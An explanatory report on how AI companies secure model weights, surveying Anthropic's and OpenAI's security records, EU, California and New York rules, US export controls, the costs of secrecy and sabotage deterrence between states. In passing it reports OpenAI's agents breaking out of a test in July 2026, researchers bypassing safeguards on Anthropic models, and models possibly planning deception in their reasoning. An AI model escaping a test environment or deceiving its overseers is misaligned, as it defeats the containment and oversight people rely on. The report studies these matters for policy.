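Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must describe its security and discuss whether it meets its own advice to the industry. In the August 2026 report, the company conceded that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. A shortfall could have obliged Anthropic to stop training under its old policy, but the new one requires it to disclose the problem and explain why it is going ahead.

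Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it said none of its models required such a review, although it was running trials. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review.

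When a review takes place, the reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see almost everything in the report and publish their disagreements, normally within 30 days. They comment on Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, but the policy doesn't require them to try to break into its systems. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked.

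Secrecy also limits who can check the company from inside. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see Anthropic's unredacted risk reports. Anthropic then reduced the minimum to 200 employees because it wanted to compartmentalise some highly sensitive information. All staff with ordinary clearance still receive a version with few redactions. The change makes a leak less likely, but fewer employees can notice when the public version hides something important.

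### What staff and outsiders report

The most detailed account of security at OpenAI is the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. Its five sources described the shared code repository and said employees had raised concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

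Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and OpenAI did not always check whether the changes had made them easier to attack. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, but the investigation does not attribute this to an unreviewed change.

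OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

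The break-in by Hacktron's three researchers in July supports the critics' concern about the shared code repository, although most of the critics are anonymous and the former employees among them may have grievances. OpenAI also would probably not have moved a quarter of a large engineering group if it had thought its defences were adequate. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an assessment of whether the work since August has made its models harder to steal.

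Anthropic has had failures as well. A few contractors at companies that supply training data exploited a flaw to get a key for models they were not supposed to use, and Anthropic found out only when an outsider warned it in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most dangerous models, without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

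Outside estimates of the companies' overall security have changed little. Jeffrey, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, gave an "informed guess" in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Almost three years later, the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Neither estimate comes from a published audit.

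AI has made attacks easier, so a company has to keep improving its security just to remain at SL3. Anthropic, for example, had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen by early 2024. Jeffrey expected commercial incentives to take companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. The later estimate is consistent with his forecast. But models have become much more capable since 2024, so the same level of security now protects something more valuable.

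### What European law asks

The European Union has the most specific rules on theft. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical equipment that holds it. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

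A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Each company that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These attackers must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. The code's measures for unreleased weights are recording every place where copies are stored, encrypting the copies, limiting which people and software can reach them, and screening people who might get access. A company can choose other measures if they achieve the same result.

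The code doesn't require every company to plan for an attack by a state. A company has to consider how capable its model is and who might want it, but it sets its own security goal. The duty to protect a model ends when someone publishes a more capable one for anyone to download. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four to seven months, so a company that stopped improving its model might soon have no duty under the code to protect it. This exemption makes sense if misuse is the only worry, because criminals could download the better model instead.

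OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show another way that its protection is adequate. The code goes further on insiders than Anthropic's 2025 policy did, because it makes no exception for people who work with the weights. Anthropic covers such legal requirements in a separate compliance document, so its own policy doesn't list everything it must do.

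If thieves copy a model's weights, the code also requires the company to tell the European authorities within five days of finding out, even if nobody has yet used the copy to do harm.

### What California and New York ask

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

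SB 53 does not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. A company could comply with the law by accurately describing modest security and following that description. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that this flexibility is deliberate. California trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence for better rules later.

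However, the law may produce little evidence about theft. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. A company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and used it for research, though this kind of theft matters most for an arms race.

New York's legislature initially went further. As passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have required security that reduced the risk of theft or misuse "including by sophisticated actors". It would also have made companies report stolen weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January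 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident.

### What the US government has done

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to create a secret process for measuring how well models can hack, and a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. MeriTalk reports that developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order says this does not authorise compulsory licences. Its reported measures do not set a minimum standard for protecting model weights.

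Ten days later the government reportedly used a much stronger power against Anthropic. According to Mills, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get an export licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models abroad or giving foreigners access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and potentially get unrestricted help with hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off worldwide.

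| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to Mills |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires export licences for Mythos and Fable |
| 26 June | It exempts about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies that use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | It lifts the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores worldwide access to Fable 5 |

Mills wrote for Auton AI News, a small specialist website. The 80,000 Hours account of the forced shutdown supports the outline of the story but not every detail of the licence.

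Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration wrote a general rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply, so the 2026 letter may well have been the first such control to take effect.

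Export controls restrict what a model's owner does with it, and thieves will ignore them. The controls can still make theft harder by reducing the number of foreign data centres that hold copies of the model and the number of people who can access those copies. The rule about foreign employees could have a similar effect, but it would exclude people because of their nationality rather than anything they had done, and it would not apply to American insiders.

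## What strong secrecy costs

Strong security slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their first two levels of protection for algorithmic insights to add little work. Staff would begin to notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole company operates.

At level 4, a researcher could work remotely only from places the company had approved. She would face strict rules on foreign travel, have to report certain relationships and be screened whenever she left a secure area. The company would review her publications and set rules for her social media posts. She could not use an AI coding assistant that ran on outside computers. She would also have to take holidays, because some wrongdoing is discovered only when someone else takes over the job. Level 5 would ban remote work altogether, and its restrictions would stay in force even if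 a critical system broke down.

A company might also lose many of its staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would drive them abroad, where some would presumably join competitors.

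The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were expensive and that states were hard to stop without them. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense.

### Who pays for security

Suppose strong security slows a leading company's research by 10 percent, and its nearest rival is four months behind and does not slow down. The lead then shrinks by 1.2 months a year. Without the security, the rival might steal the leader's newest weights once a year and run them without improving them, which would leave it about 3.3 months behind on average.

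In the first year the two losses are about equal, because the company with strong security has an average lead of 3.4 months. But by the end of the second year its lead is down to 1.6 months, while the company that suffers a theft every year is still 3.3 months ahead on average. A company that cared only about its lead might therefore prefer to accept the thefts.

The result depends on the 10 percent, an invented figure. A rival that could improve the stolen model, or that stole insights as well, would gain more than in this example. The company's calculation also leaves out the harm that criminals might do to other people with a stolen model. Because the company pays the whole cost of security and gets only part of the benefit, it is likely to spend too little on security.

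Shared requirements would remove some of the disadvantage. If every American company slowed down by 10 percent, none would fall behind the others. A company such as Google DeepMind, whose security may depend on what other developers do, would have less reason to wait for them. Chipmakers would have more reason to build protection into their chips if all their large customers needed it.

The requirements would not apply to a foreign rival, though, so the American lead over China could still shrink as in the example. They would also be harder on small companies, because a shielded building costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one.

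Governments could pay part of the cost. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that a single company can't justify commercially, and recommends that governments share classified information about attackers. Some of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from several of the recommendations. The case for public money is still reasonable, because theft can harm people with no connection to the company.

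### Safety research behind closed doors

Secrecy can also make a technology more dangerous by keeping people from learning about its failures. In 1975 an accident at a nuclear power station near Leningrad revealed dangerous behaviour in a type of Soviet reactor also used at Chernobyl. After one of Chernobyl's reactors exploded in 1986, an international panel of safety experts found that the plant's operators had not known what caused the earlier accident.

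AI companies also learn from each other's failures, but someone who shares information about those failures can get into trouble. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

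Strong secrecy also makes it harder to let in outside examiners. A thorough test of an AI model may require access to the model without its filters, or to records of how the company trained it, and each examiner with that access could leak what they see. Inside a company, compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who can spot a problem, because an employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous.

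Employees who notice a problem may be afraid to speak up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists revealed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include channels and protection for whistleblowers at level 2, but at level 3 they add a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment. An employee who has signed several may not know what she can legally tell a regulator. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, so they can raise an alarm without publishing secrets.

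A company can avoid much of this conflict by guarding its weights and publishing its safety findings. A paper on how to detect deception in a model doesn't let anyone run that model. Accounts of accidents, descriptions of failed safeguards and most test scores would also do little to help someone build a copy. Outside researchers can often test a model through software that returns only the results, as most of the company's own engineers would.

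Safety research cannot be kept separate from capabilities research when a safety finding reveals how to make a model more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to get AI systems to do what people want. The method also made language models far more useful, so rivals had reason to want it.

A model's written reasoning poses a similar problem, because safety researchers read it for signs that the model is planning to deceive its users, but it is also the most valuable material for distillation. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. This made copying harder but also kept outside researchers from checking the reasoning.

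Test results can also be sensitive. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network may show attackers a method that works. The company can give the details to the people who need to repair the flaw and publish only the general result. But a company that decides for itself what to leave out could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings. An outside reviewer with access to the full report could check for this.

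### When inspectors learn too much

Governments might agree to limit dangerous AI work, but each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse the inspections that could provide such proof because inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and use it to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, they argue, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

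In their mathematical model, one state might build weapons in secret and another monitors it. The following example uses their condition for an agreement to hold, with invented numbers and with future gains counted at full value:

1. Cheating costs the first state 1 and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon in each period. A state with the weapon would be 60 better off than a state that got caught and punished, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5.
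2. The agreement is worth 10 more to the state than punishment. It loses this 10 if it gets the weapon, because the weapon then becomes known, or if it fails to get the weapon and the monitors notice the attempt.
3. If the monitors notice a failed attempt with probability τ, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ). Cheating stops paying when τ reaches about 44 percent.

Inspections must therefore detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts, but they must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. If that danger begins at a detection rate of 60 percent, any rate between 44 and 60 percent will work. If it begins at 30 percent, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

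Coe and Vaynman compare several historical cases:

| What states wanted to limit | What rivals could see without inspections | What inspections threatened to reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Enough, because ships took years to build | Nothing, because nobody needed inspections | Treaties limited them until the mid-1930s |
| Armies and aircraft in the same period | Too little, because civilian factories and workers could quickly switch to military use | Britain's low stocks of war material, among other things | No agreement |
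| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991 to 2003 | Too little, because Iraq had hidden earlier programmes | How Saddam Hussein's guards protected him | No lasting agreement |
| US and Soviet medium-range missiles, talks of 1980 to 1983 | Too little, because the missiles could move | Secrets about other weapons | No agreement |
| The same missiles, talks of 1985 to 1987 | Too little | Much less, because the inspections were narrower | A treaty banning them |

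Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections could endanger Saddam because the office that had hidden the programmes also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war if Saddam could have proved the programmes were suspended without endangering himself. That is hard to establish, because the US government had other reasons for invading and Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

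The missile talks are better evidence, because the same two countries negotiated over the same weapons both times. In the second round, the United States proposed inspections at a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles made there. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985 and was more willing to compromise.

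### Checking an AI agreement

Governments want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). They faced this problem with aircraft between the world wars and now face it with AI. The chips that run a customer service chatbot one week could help train a dangerous model the next.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the world should prepare a way to halt dangerous AI development, and suggests monitoring the chips it uses. Advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, which are easy to detect and count, and only a few companies make them. But some chips may be in secret military buildings, where foreign inspectors would be unwelcome. Better training methods may also reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous work, so inspectors would have to check more sites, and smaller ones.

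To find out whether a developer is training a forbidden model, inspectors might need to read its code, because counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The code contains some of the insights the developer most wants to protect.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that report some of this information themselves. A chip could show which country it is in by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known places. It could use cryptography to prove to a trusted authority that nobody had tampered with it. It could also require permission before connecting to unapproved chips or switching from running models to training them. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to stop smuggling, but the same features could help a country prove, without revealing any weights, that it was keeping an agreement.

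They also suggest that an AI model could read a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was complying. They call this idea speculative. Like the missile sensor, the model would reveal one fact and hide the rest. A yes-or-no answer every day reveals at most 365 bits of information a year, whereas a 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits.

Both sides would have to trust the checking system. The inspected country would worry that the system secretly sent out more than the answer, and the other country would worry that someone had rigged it to give a yes. Chips that report their location also show a rival where to aim its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the chip features to be perfectly secure, and confidential computing, which some of them would depend on, still needs work.

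Strong security can make inspections easier as well as harder. A country that relies on hiding its data centres can't let inspectors in, but one that keeps its AI models' weights in tamper-proof hardware can admit inspectors with less risk.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI) published a strategy together. They doubt that a treaty would work without the threat of force. They think a country on the verge of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at almost all mental work) would frighten its rivals, because it might either lose control of the AI or keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little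 reason to try.

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other. A rival could escalate in steps:

1. It spies on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. It secretly steals weights, corrupts the training process or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks the data centre or its power supply with hacking tools.
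4. It bombs the data centre or the power plant.
5. It attacks many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this deterrent already exists because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres. Their model is a 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They add that burying a data centre would be a poor defence, because it could take three to five times as long to build and insiders and hackers could still get in.

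Strong security could weaken this deterrent in two ways. A government that can't see into a rival's project may miss a real danger, or assume the worst and attack a harmless project. It may also lose the ability to sabotage the project secretly. *Against racing to AGI* considers deterrence promising but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. It also expects AI to improve surveillance, which could make secret sabotage harder.

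Secret sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI training runs are unpredictable, so an attack could pass for an ordinary failure. That lowers the risk of a crisis, but a government that blames bad luck will try again. An open attack is a clearer warning, but it is more likely to start a war.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, against a project that might never have become dangerous. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. Destroying a data centre might have a similar effect, especially if the developer had copies of its model elsewhere.

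The national deterrence strategy that *AI Security Priorities* ranks first aims for nearly the opposite, which is to protect AI projects from sabotage. The United States could try to protect its own projects while threatening everyone else's, but rivals would have little reason to accept that.

Hendrycks and colleagues want better protection for weights, but they think keeping out the most capable states is implausible. Trying could take years, deprive American companies of many of their best researchers and increase the risk of escalation under MAIM. They would instead protect weights against well-funded terrorists and against insiders who want to publish them, which is roughly what RAND's SL3 is for. They think public release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it would let terrorists download the model.

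Defences would then have to stop criminals but not intelligence agencies, which would be difficult while AI was making skilled attacks easier for both. States also lose control of what they steal or build, as happened with the NSA's hacking tools and A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs. If the United States allowed China to steal a dangerous model, it would have to rely on China to keep that model from terrorists.
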